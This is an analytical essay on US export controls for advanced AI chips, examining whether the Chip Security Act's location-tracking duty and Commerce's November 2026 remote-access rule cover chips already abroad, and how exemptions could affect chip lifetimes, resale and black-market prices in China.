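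The argument for exemption is based on verb tense. The duty covers a chip "that is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred", while the enforcement paragraph covers a chip that "has been exported". Courts usually assume that Congress intends different meanings when it uses different tenses in the same section. The Dictionary Act, a federal statute on how to read federal laws, provides that the present tense includes the future, and in *Carr v. United States* (2010) the Supreme Court inferred from this that the present tense generally doesn't include the past. On this reading, the Malaysian company has no duty because it exported nothing after the law took effect.

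The argument against is that "a product that is exported" could mean a chip that is now abroad. The May 2025 bill required a chip to have location verification "before" it was exported, which could apply only to new shipments. Huizenga removed that word from the main duty in the June amendment, although the amendment does require any later enhancements "at the time the product is exported". Audits at the buyer's site can happen only after delivery, and they work as well on a chip from 2024 as on one from 2028.

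The first reading is stronger. The new option of audits is enough to explain the removal of "before", since no exporter could finish an audit before shipping. Removing the word would also be an odd way to place a duty on every existing owner abroad. The Malaysian company therefore probably has no duty to install anything or to admit inspectors.

Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment would still let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered chip already exported, and keep a record of where it is and who uses it. The amendment widens the group that must supply information for the record, from holders of export licenses or other authorizations to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security of chips "being exported". Nvidia fits that description as long as it keeps exporting, so Commerce could ask it for whatever it knows about old chips.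 A foreign owner who has stopped buying is harder to compel. Commerce would not have to use these powers, and how much it found out would depend on its budget and on whether host governments let its inspectors in.

The exemption also ends easily. If the Malaysian company sells its chips to another firm in Malaysia, the duty applies because the sale is an in-country transfer. The duty may also apply if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner but are put to a new use, because a change of end use counts as a transfer too. Old coal plants similarly lost their exemption when their owners modified them.

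### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House approved its defense bill on July 22, 2026 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). By then, an effort was already under way to add three export-control measures aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act, and Beijing condemned the measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-November, lawmakers were still considering all three for the Senate's version.

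Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of December 4, negotiators were expected to release the text within days.

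Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will very probably become law in some form. Faisal summarizes the current version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows alternatives to electronic tracking. Whether it will cover chips that stay where they are is less certain, because that depends on a few words that negotiators could still change.

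### The Commerce rule on remote access

Commerce's rule concerns who uses a chip. Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. Commerce had held since 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein). The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips abroad, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, a 2026 announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls.

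The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

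"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, scores about 36,000, so the threshold is about 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers that share work as a single system count together. An operator could still rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company from each of several unconnected sites without reaching the threshold at any of them.

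This rule clearly applies to some chips that were abroad before it existed. If a data center begins serving these companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Unlike old coal plants, whose exemption had no end date, a data center that was already serving these companies before publication has 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue.

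Commerce names "future export restrictions" as the penalty for missing the 90-day deadline. That threat is serious only for data centers that plan to buy the next generation of American chips. The penalty's legal basis may also be open to challenge, given Commerce's earlier position on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable".

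Commerce also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the seller meets reporting rules. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, so the Malaysian company in the earlier example would now generally need a license to sell its H100s to a local firm, whether or not the Chip Security Act becomes law.

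Commerce's summary of the rule describes licenses, customer checks and reports, but no duty to track a chip's location. A license application records a name and an address, but it gives Commerce no way to confirm that the chips are still there.

### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia's November 30 announcement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, which are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. According to Faisal, these companies must adopt Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits.

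Nvidia is imposing this requirement on customers, whose older chips can also run the software if it supports them. So a private company may end up tracking chips that the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't cover. But Nvidia has little leverage over anyone who isn't buying from it. A university, a bank with its own servers or a firm that bought used H100s from a reseller isn't a neocloud customer. Nvidia could also drop the requirement at any time, and it has no control over other makers' AI chips.

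The software's reach also depends on the chip's age. Nvidia introduced signed attestation with the H100, a chip from its older Hopper generation, so that cloud customers could confirm they were using genuine hardware before sending it private data. According to trade reports, however, attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The reports may leave out Hopper because its attestation feature is part of a special security mode that the owner has to switch on.

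Hopper chips are a large part of what companies installed between 2022 and 2024. If Nvidia extended its location checks to them, their owners would need only new software. Chips from the generation before Hopper, such as the A100, lack the feature, so a timed reply would show that some machine was nearby without proving which one.

### Exempt chips and untracked chips

A chip can escape tracking because the law leaves it out, because it can't prove its identity electronically, or because nobody has a record of who holds it. The June amendment and the November rule treat the main cases as follows:

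| Chip | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Commerce's November rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | No duty | No license needed while it stays there |
| Abroad, same owner and same use | Probably no duty, but Commerce may check and record it | License needed if it helps to serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Abroad, sold within the same country | Must have a security mechanism | License needed in some countries |
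| Smuggled into China | Must have a security mechanism | License needed, which the smuggler never had |

An exempt chip can be easy to find. An H100 in a large American company's data center in Virginia is exempt from the Chip Security Act, but its owner has a record of it and Nvidia knows who bought it. The law fully covers smuggled chips, but no authority or manufacturer can locate them. Widening the legal duty wouldn't help with them unless someone could first connect each chip to a holder.

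Regulators can work around a chip's technical limits more easily than missing records. An A100 can't sign a reply, but an inspector can read its serial number, and the June amendment allows audits for such cases. An audit works only if Commerce knows which building to visit. Nvidia can say who first bought a chip, but after two or three resales, tracing it may depend on distributors who kept poor records or had reason to keep none.

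## Whether exempt chips would stay in use longer

A tracking rule that exempts old AI chips could keep them in use longer if it made new chips more expensive to own, the old chips could do the same work, owners responded to the difference in cost, and the exemption lasted long enough to affect their plans. This is an inference from the evidence on coal plants, because no US law yet requires owners to track exported chips and nobody has been able to measure how they would respond. The effect would probably be tiny for most owners, since tracking costs so little. The argument is much stronger for owners who don't want anyone to know where their chips are.

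### What tracking adds to the cost of a new chip

EPA estimates that pollution controls make up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost of a new coal plant, which means they add 25 to 37 percent to the cost of a plant built without them. By contrast, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. The software also shows owners how well their machines are working, whereas a scrubber's only benefit to a coal plant's owner is compliance with the law.

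Free software still takes staff time to install, check for security problems and explain to auditors. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the price of an H100 in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. One percent of that is $400 per chip. For an owner of 1,000 chips, this comes to $400,000, which seems a generous allowance because it would pay an engineer for a year or more. A company with eight chips would have only $3,200, and a single on-site audit could cost more.

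Waiting for a license may cost more than tracking. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 earned about $32,500 in its first year after running costs, but will earn only about $12,000 a year from the fourth year on, because rents have fallen. If the chip had arrived a month late, its owner would have lost about $2,700 in early earnings and gained about $1,000 from an extra month at the end of the chip's life. The net loss of $1,700 is about 4 percent of the chip's price.

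Commerce's new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries can cause such delays with or without tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that buyers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said the company, an American business with customers in Malaysia, would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved. If tracking shortened the wait by even a month, it could save a buyer more than it cost. The rule would then make new chips more attractive and lead owners to replace old ones sooner.

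### From a higher price to a delay

Chips improve so fast that even a large compliance cost would delay replacement much less than such costs did for coal plants. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Suppose an owner will replace an old chip once new computing power becomes cheap enough. If a rule raises the price of new chips by a fraction *x*, and computing per dollar improves by a fraction *g* each year, the owner waits until progress has cancelled the increase. The delay in years is

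ln(1 + *x*) / ln(1 + *g*).

| Yearly improvement in computing per dollar | 1% added cost | 5% added cost | 20% added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 12 days | 58 days | 7.1 months |
| 49% | 9 days | 45 days | 5.5 months |
| 66% | 7 days | 35 days | 4.3 months |

At Epoch's central estimate, a cost as large as a scrubber's (25 to 37 percent) would delay chip replacement by about seven to nine and a half months, compared with 16 years in the worked example for coal. Adding a fixed cost for space and power would change the replacement date but not the length of the delay.

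Epoch's estimate uses peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications, and it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. That doesn't seem to distort the trend much, since Nvidia's H100 in early 2023 and its GB300 in late 2025 alone imply an improvement of about 48 percent a year.

Progress is uneven, however. Computing per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If improvement stayed at 6 percent a year, a 20 percent cost would delay replacement by three years and a 1 percent cost by two months. The actual delay would usually be shorter, because a slow period ends when the next generation of chips arrives.

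Many owners will never replace their chips, but a rule that raises the cost of new chips can help them by raising the rent they can charge. Zeoli calculates that the rent for an A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, has fallen by about 18 percent a year. If rents rose by the same percentage as the cost of new chips, a 1 percent increase would offset about 18 days of that decline, and a 20 percent increase would offset 11 months.

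The exempt chips would also be a small part of the total by the time owners were ready to retire them. If the number of chips in use grows by 50 percent a year, the chips in use when a rule begins will make up less than a tenth of the total after six years, and an even smaller share of the computing power. Exempt coal plants, by contrast, made up most of the fleet for decades.

### How long chips stay in service

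The exemption can matter only if chips still work when owners retire them, and most do. Google shut down its last cloud machines with P100 chips in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud after eight years, and both companies dropped the K80 after about seven, though the chips still worked in all these cases.

A widely repeated failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from a misreading of Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. Meta counted faults that interrupted training, most of which a restart can fix. Zeoli prefers records from Delta, a cluster at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on only about two replaced chips in five months, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even if the true rate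 were three times higher, it would be far below the replacement rate expected if chips lasted only three years.

Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry has argued that this is too long and will lead them to understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can still work without having justified its price. The decision to retire a chip, though, depends on whether it still earns more than it costs to run and whether something better could use its place. The accounting life is as irrelevant to that decision as an old power plant's original price is to the decision to close it.

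Old chips currently earn far more than that. An A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, by Zeoli's figures. At an 18 percent yearly decline, a rent of $1.30 would fall to the running cost in almost six years, when the A100 would be about 12 years old. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, has said the company rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price when their first contract ended.

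Owners are therefore keeping old chips for years even though no tracking rule exists. As with the coal plant in the earlier example, an exemption doesn't affect when they retire chips during that time. It could matter only near the end of a chip's use, perhaps in the early 2030s for chips that companies are installing now.

### How well an old chip can replace a new one

Many customers appear willing to pay more for the same amount of computing if it comes from newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for a B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, while Zeoli gives $2.75 for an H100 in mid-September. The B200 rented for about 3.5 times as much as the H100 but has only about 2.3 times the peak computing power. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different measures, ten weeks apart.

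Posted prices also show strong demand for chips that are a few years old. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks 17 GPU models at 75 providers. The median price for models from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The price for the newest group more than doubled, from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that rise probably reflects a changing mix of models and providers. The price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Old chips can do a lot of useful work, but a customer who needs the latest hardware won't switch to an A100 just because new chips cost slightly more.

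Demand affects these prices far more than tracking could. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to growing use of Anthropic's models and of open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips.

The shortage may now be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, although EconoTimes reported that H100 and H200 rents still rose in the week to November 28. Falling rents would make old chips unprofitable to run sooner, and a rule that added 1 percent to the cost of new chips would barely delay that.

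### Scarce power and space

When a data center can't get more electricity, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use more profitably. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. A kilowatt can therefore run two and a half A100s, which rent for about $2.50 to $4 an hour in total, or one B200, which rents for $9.52 an hour. The owner still has to buy the B200, but a 1 percent increase in its price would barely affect the decision to replace the A100s.

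Scarce power can also keep old chips in use, because their owners already have somewhere to run them. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power supplies and cooling. If an older data center can't house Blackwell machines without a rebuild, its owner has to weigh the cost of rebuilding against the rental income from the A100s already there, and may reasonably keep the A100s running for years. Anyone who found that untracked chips were lasting longer would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the difference to the exemption.

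### Owners who don't want anyone to find their chips

The software is also free for a company using smuggled chips, but the main drawback of tracking is the risk of getting caught. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that tracking will expose it soon after it buys a chip, and that it will then lose the chip. It has to buy two chips, on average, for each one it keeps, which doubles the effective price and, at Epoch's rate of progress, delays replacement by 1.7 years.

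If the company thinks it can't use a tracked chip at all, it will keep its untracked ones until they fail or become useless for its work. At a replacement rate of 1 percent a year, 90 of every 100 chips would still work after ten years. The rate may rise with age, and a company that hides its chips may struggle to get repairs. But it can combine working parts from several machines, and it has much less reason than a commercial cloud company to care that newer chips are cheaper to run.

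Lawful owners may have reasons for secrecy too. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence sends operating data from the owner's machines to a cloud service. A company that competes with Nvidia's other customers might not want its supplier to see how busy those machines are. A government might fear that the manufacturer could disable its chips in a crisis. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia over its verification functions, and that it was unclear whether Nvidia could disable a chip remotely. Nvidia says that customers install the software themselves and that it has no hidden access.

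How much secrecy an owner would lose depends on the method. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That precision wouldn't bother a bank whose data center has a public address, but it could be enough to expose a smuggler who claims that chips are in Malaysia when they are in China.

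### Whether the exemption would last

Tracking software costs about the same to install on an old chip as on a new one, so chip owners can't argue, as coal plant owners did, that a retrofit costs too much. Fleet Intelligence already runs on Hopper chips, though without attestation. Nvidia could extend the requirement to many chips it has already shipped by making installation a condition of the next sale.

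Nvidia hasn't yet said publicly whether it will exempt chips already shipped. According to Voltgrid News, it gave no start date for its requirement on foreign neoclouds, no list of covered chips and no penalty for companies that refuse. Even if all 100,000 chips now using the software were B200s, they would provide only about half a percent of the world's estimated AI computing power. Most installed chips still don't use the software, but Hopper and later chips can be added at low cost, so their owners have little reason to count on a permanent exemption.

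Nvidia has little leverage over companies that can't legally buy from it, so the exemption will probably last longest in practice for the owners who value secrecy most and have the strongest reason to keep using old chips.

### Duties that begin when a chip changes hands

Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, selling a chip that is already abroad would probably end its exemption, so owners might keep chips they would otherwise sell.

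A sale makes sense when the buyer values the chip more than the seller does. Suppose a used chip is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer. A sale can still benefit both if tracking costs $100, but not if the audit and paperwork cost $1,500, which is more than the $1,000 difference. A fixed cost would mainly discourage small sales, since a $50,000 audit comes to $50 per chip in a sale of 1,000 chips but $2,500 per chip in a sale of 20.

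Large owners rarely sell their chips anyway. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that an installed rack usually stays where it is because a hall with power and cooling is harder to get than the chips. When a contract ends, the owner rents the same machines to someone else. Loan agreements already forbid three neoclouds, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, from selling their chip servers in the ordinary course of business. Rajgopal says that Meta never sells its chips and describes the used market as thin.

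The duty would therefore mostly affect smaller owners and dealers in loose chips. Their market may grow as the large stock of chips from the mid-2020s ages. At an industry conference in 2026, Linda Li of Re-Teck, which recovers used hardware, argued that owners should plan for a chip's reuse before first installing it (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck would benefit from such planning, but the advice is sensible if resale might later require an audit or a license.

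Even a duty that discouraged many sales might not lengthen the chips' lives. Some owners would keep using a chip themselves or rent it out, but others would have no further use for it and would scrap it if selling became too much trouble. Gruenspecht's reasoning about cars applies in reverse, since anything that lowers the value of a working used chip makes its owner less willing to repair and keep it. A duty on resale could therefore keep chips with their first owners longer, yet cause them to be taken out of use sooner.

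### What data would show an effect

Chips could show the effect of an exemption more clearly than coal boilers did. Bialek and colleagues had to compare exempt boilers with ones that were 25 years younger on average. A B300 delivered to Malaysia a month before a tracking duty began would be the same product as one delivered a month after, and almost the same age. If the first stayed in service longer, the difference would be hard to attribute to age or technology. A comparison with identical chips in the United States, where the duty doesn't apply, could show how much of any change came from the market.

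The test would need a record of each chip's model, delivery date, location and shutdown date. Companies don't publish this. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public statements, and chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more than its rivals. The record Commerce could keep under the June amendment would help if it included shutdown dates and the department let researchers use it. Results on retirement would take years, because chips delivered in 2027 may run until the mid-2030s.

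Rental and resale prices could provide evidence sooner. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes indexes of hourly market prices for the A100, H100 and B200. These indexes combine prices from across the market, so they can't show whether customers pay more for an untracked H100 than for a tracked one. That would require separate prices for tracked and untracked chips.

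Researchers could count chip resales in Malaysia before and after the duty began, and compare them with those in the United States. A rush of sales just before the start date would show that owners wanted to avoid the duty. A lasting drop afterwards would be better evidence that they were keeping chips they would otherwise have sold.

None of these measures could detect a nine-day delay in a market where rents have changed by 38 percent in five months. Researchers could detect a delay of a year or more if they had records for the right owners, but the owners who gain most from secrecy are the least likely to appear in them.

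## Whether untracked chips would become more valuable

A tracking rule would probably make most untracked chips a little less valuable and a few much more valuable. A lawful buyer has little use for a chip that nobody can verify, but a company that can't legally buy a tracked chip may pay several times the normal price for an untracked one. Chinese buyers already pay such prices for smuggled chips, though mostly to get a banned chip at all.

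### What goes into the price

Suppose a tracked chip sells for *V*, which reflects the computing it provides. A buyer will pay up to

*P* = *V* + *k* + *s* − *l* − *m* − *x*

for an untracked chip of the same model. Here *k* is the cost of complying with the tracking rule, which the buyer avoids, and *s* is what secrecy is worth to that buyer. The deductions are for legal risk (*l*), missing repairs and support (*m*), and income lost because approved clouds and careful customers won't use the chip (*x*).

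A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States, or roughly $70,000 per chip. The table assumes that tracking costs 1 percent of the price of a chip. A company that expects to lose half of its tracked chips to enforcement must buy two to keep one, so the table values secrecy for that company at the price of a second chip. The deductions in the table are invented.

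| | Lawful cloud company | Company under an export ban |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked chip | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Tracking cost avoided | +$700 | +$700 |
| Secrecy | 0 | +$70,000 |
| Legal risk | −$1,400 | −$7,000 |
| Missing support | −$3,500 | −$3,500 |
| Lost customers | −$7,000 | 0 |
| Most the buyer will pay | $58,800 | $130,200 |

The market price depends on how many untracked chips there are. If 100,000 are for sale and secretive buyers want only 40,000, sellers have to offer the rest to ordinary buyers. The price then settles near $59,000 for all buyers, including the secretive ones. Once fewer than 40,000 are left, secretive buyers have to outbid each other and the price can climb towards $130,000. The same chip can sell at a discount one year and at a large premium a few years later.

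### A stock that can only shrink

The supply of exempt chips abroad would be fixed from the day a tracking rule began, because it would consist only of chips already there. Nvidia has a reason to make more ordinary chips when their price rises, but it could not make more of these. New chips sold inside the United States would also be exempt, but exporting one would bring it under the rule. Smugglers could still add untracked chips abroad by breaking the rule.

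After that, the stock of exempt chips shrinks. Chips rarely fail, so most of the decline would come from owners who sell their chips and lose the exemption, install tracking software, or scrap chips they no longer need. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the exempt chips would soon be a small part of the total. But their price depends little on that share and mainly on how many exempt chips remain for each buyer who insists on one.

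Obsolescence pushes the price of untracked chips down. If the computing a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year, the work of a $70,000 chip will cost about $21,000 on new hardware three years later. To hold its price, an untracked chip that first sold for $140,000 would then have to sell for 6.6 times what the same computing costs on new hardware. Few buyers would pay that if they had any alternative.

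Scarcity has raised the price of an aging chip at least once. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, cost about 200,000 yuan in China in late 2025 and up to 600,000 yuan by mid-2026. Elsewhere, the price of renting an A100 had been falling by about 18 percent a year.

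### What restricted chips cost in China

The best price record is for B300 servers, which US law bars from China. The earlier figures come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (April 2026), a Reuters story, and 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. Later figures come from Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026), and 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

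| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | The Standard |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 4.1 | Caijing |
| October 10, 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 | Caijing |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
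| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

Most of the multiples are based on an assumed US price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 since then. The premium was much smaller in 2025. DIGITIMES reported that in July, eight-chip servers with the slightly older B200 cost 50 percent more than the standard price.

Older chips also became expensive. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, puts an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about triple its price a year earlier. The US government had already approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers. Beijing was the main obstacle, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending import approval. So at least for this model, much of the premium did not come from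 American rules.

These figures are mostly asking prices, so they warrant some caution. One broker Caijing followed spent two months in the trade without closing a sale. One evening the broker joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a Shenzhen hotel for a seller of B300s, and all of them turned out to be middlemen.

Rents are another reason to doubt that many buyers pay the highest prices. Outside China, a B300 server rented for $7.19 an hour per chip in late November. At that rate, a server in constant use earns about $500,000 a year before running costs, which would recover the US purchase price in a little over one year and $3 million in six. Even if Chinese rents were twice as high, recovering $3 million would take three years. A buyer might accept that because it expects rents to rise, or because a rented chip, unlike a purchased one, can be cut off. But the quoted prices may also have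 been well above what buyers paid.

### How prices moved when the rules changed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which makes servers that use Nvidia chips, over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to The Next Web (2026), the arrest appears to have cut grey-market supply immediately, because brokers and shippers saw that the risk had grown. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by 75 percent in China and 10 percent in the US, so the Chinese price rose by about 59 percent relative to the US price.

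Part of that came from demand. Chinese AI models' share of global usage, measured in the small units of text that models process, had risen from 5 to 32 percent in a year. Four industry sources told Reuters that demand and the crackdown had both raised prices, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Commerce's November rule on remote access gives a clearer comparison, because it affected the same chip differently in different places. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York company that tracks data centers. On that index, the rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent from mid-November.

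Chinese companies that lost access to data centers abroad looked for chips in China, while the operators of those data centers looked for other customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes offers of thousands of B300s that sellers had meant for data centers serving Chinese customers. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the surge in offers directly to the rule.

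Together the two changes widened the gap between Chinese and foreign rents by about 18 percent. The periods don't match exactly, and foreign rents may have been weakening anyway. But global demand alone can't easily explain why rents moved in opposite directions. A tracking rule that made chips harder to smuggle into China might have a similar effect, raising the value of chips already there and lowering the value of many chips elsewhere.

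Looser export rules seem to reduce demand for smuggled chips. Smuggling increased in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Lifting the restriction in July appeared to reduce demand for smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* likewise predicted that more legal sales would reduce demand.

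Anyone who bought an untracked chip as an investment would therefore be betting on political decisions. An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so the stockpile in Hong Kong has nearly as much computing power as Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. If Beijing let the stockpile in, prices would probably fall a lot. China's largest internet companies are also moving their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips.

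### How many chips smugglers have moved

In that report, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

The researchers calculated the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They adjusted this total for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling but allowing for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. The final estimate averages random draws from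 both calculations.

Other estimates fall in the same range. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. Its agreement with Epoch adds only limited support, because ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed part of its method from the same work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if sellers were telling the truth. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

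Customs records provide a check that doesn't rely on sellers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. That is compatible with Epoch's total, since Malaysia is only one country, but customs records can differ for innocent reasons.

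The Supermicro case is the largest of the prosecutions. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI estimated that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which is roughly a fifth of its central estimate for all smuggling. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges against nine people over illegal exports of B300 servers. Malaysia has also opened investigations.

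### Whether buyers discount chips they can't verify

Untracked chips might instead sell for less, because buyers can't be sure what they are getting or whether they can keep it. The Chinese market provides some evidence for this.

Buyers there pay much less if they have to trust the seller to deliver. A contract that Caijing saw on September 8 priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks, about a third less than the 15 million or more that buyers paid that month for servers available immediately. Sellers have often broken such contracts because prices rose so fast. A seller who has promised a server for 7 million yuan and can get 13 million on the day it arrives would make another 6 million by breaking the contract, while a penalty of 30 percent of the contract price would cost only 2.1 million. In a related memory chip trade, a buyer paid more than 8 million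 yuan through an intermediary who disappeared with the money.

Lack of support is another drawback. Nvidia says it provides no service for restricted systems, and told the Financial Times that building data centers from smuggled chips was a "dead-end". According to The Standard, many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. These drawbacks reduce the chips' value, but a banned B300 still sells for several times its US price.

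Untracked chips don't automatically command a premium. GPU rents in China used to be lower than in the United States because smuggled chips were plentiful, but by mid-2026 they matched or exceeded US rents. The chips were equally hard to verify throughout. The change fits the earlier example, in which the price depends on whether untracked chips outnumber secretive buyers.

None of this shows how lawful buyers would treat an exempt chip in a country like Germany, where no seller yet quotes separate prices for tracked and untracked chips. Untracked chips seem more likely to sell at a modest discount than at a premium. Complying with tracking costs so little that even a small worry about repairs, resale or customers would outweigh the saving from avoiding it.

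### Where the power plant comparison fails

The owner of an exempt coal plant gains at most what compliance would have cost. If a scrubber costs $8 per MWh, nobody will pay more than that to avoid installing one. A company under an export ban can't buy a tracked chip and comply with the tracking rules, so the cost of tracking doesn't limit what it will pay for an untracked one. The most it will pay depends on the prices of smuggled new chips, domestic chips and whatever computing it can still rent.

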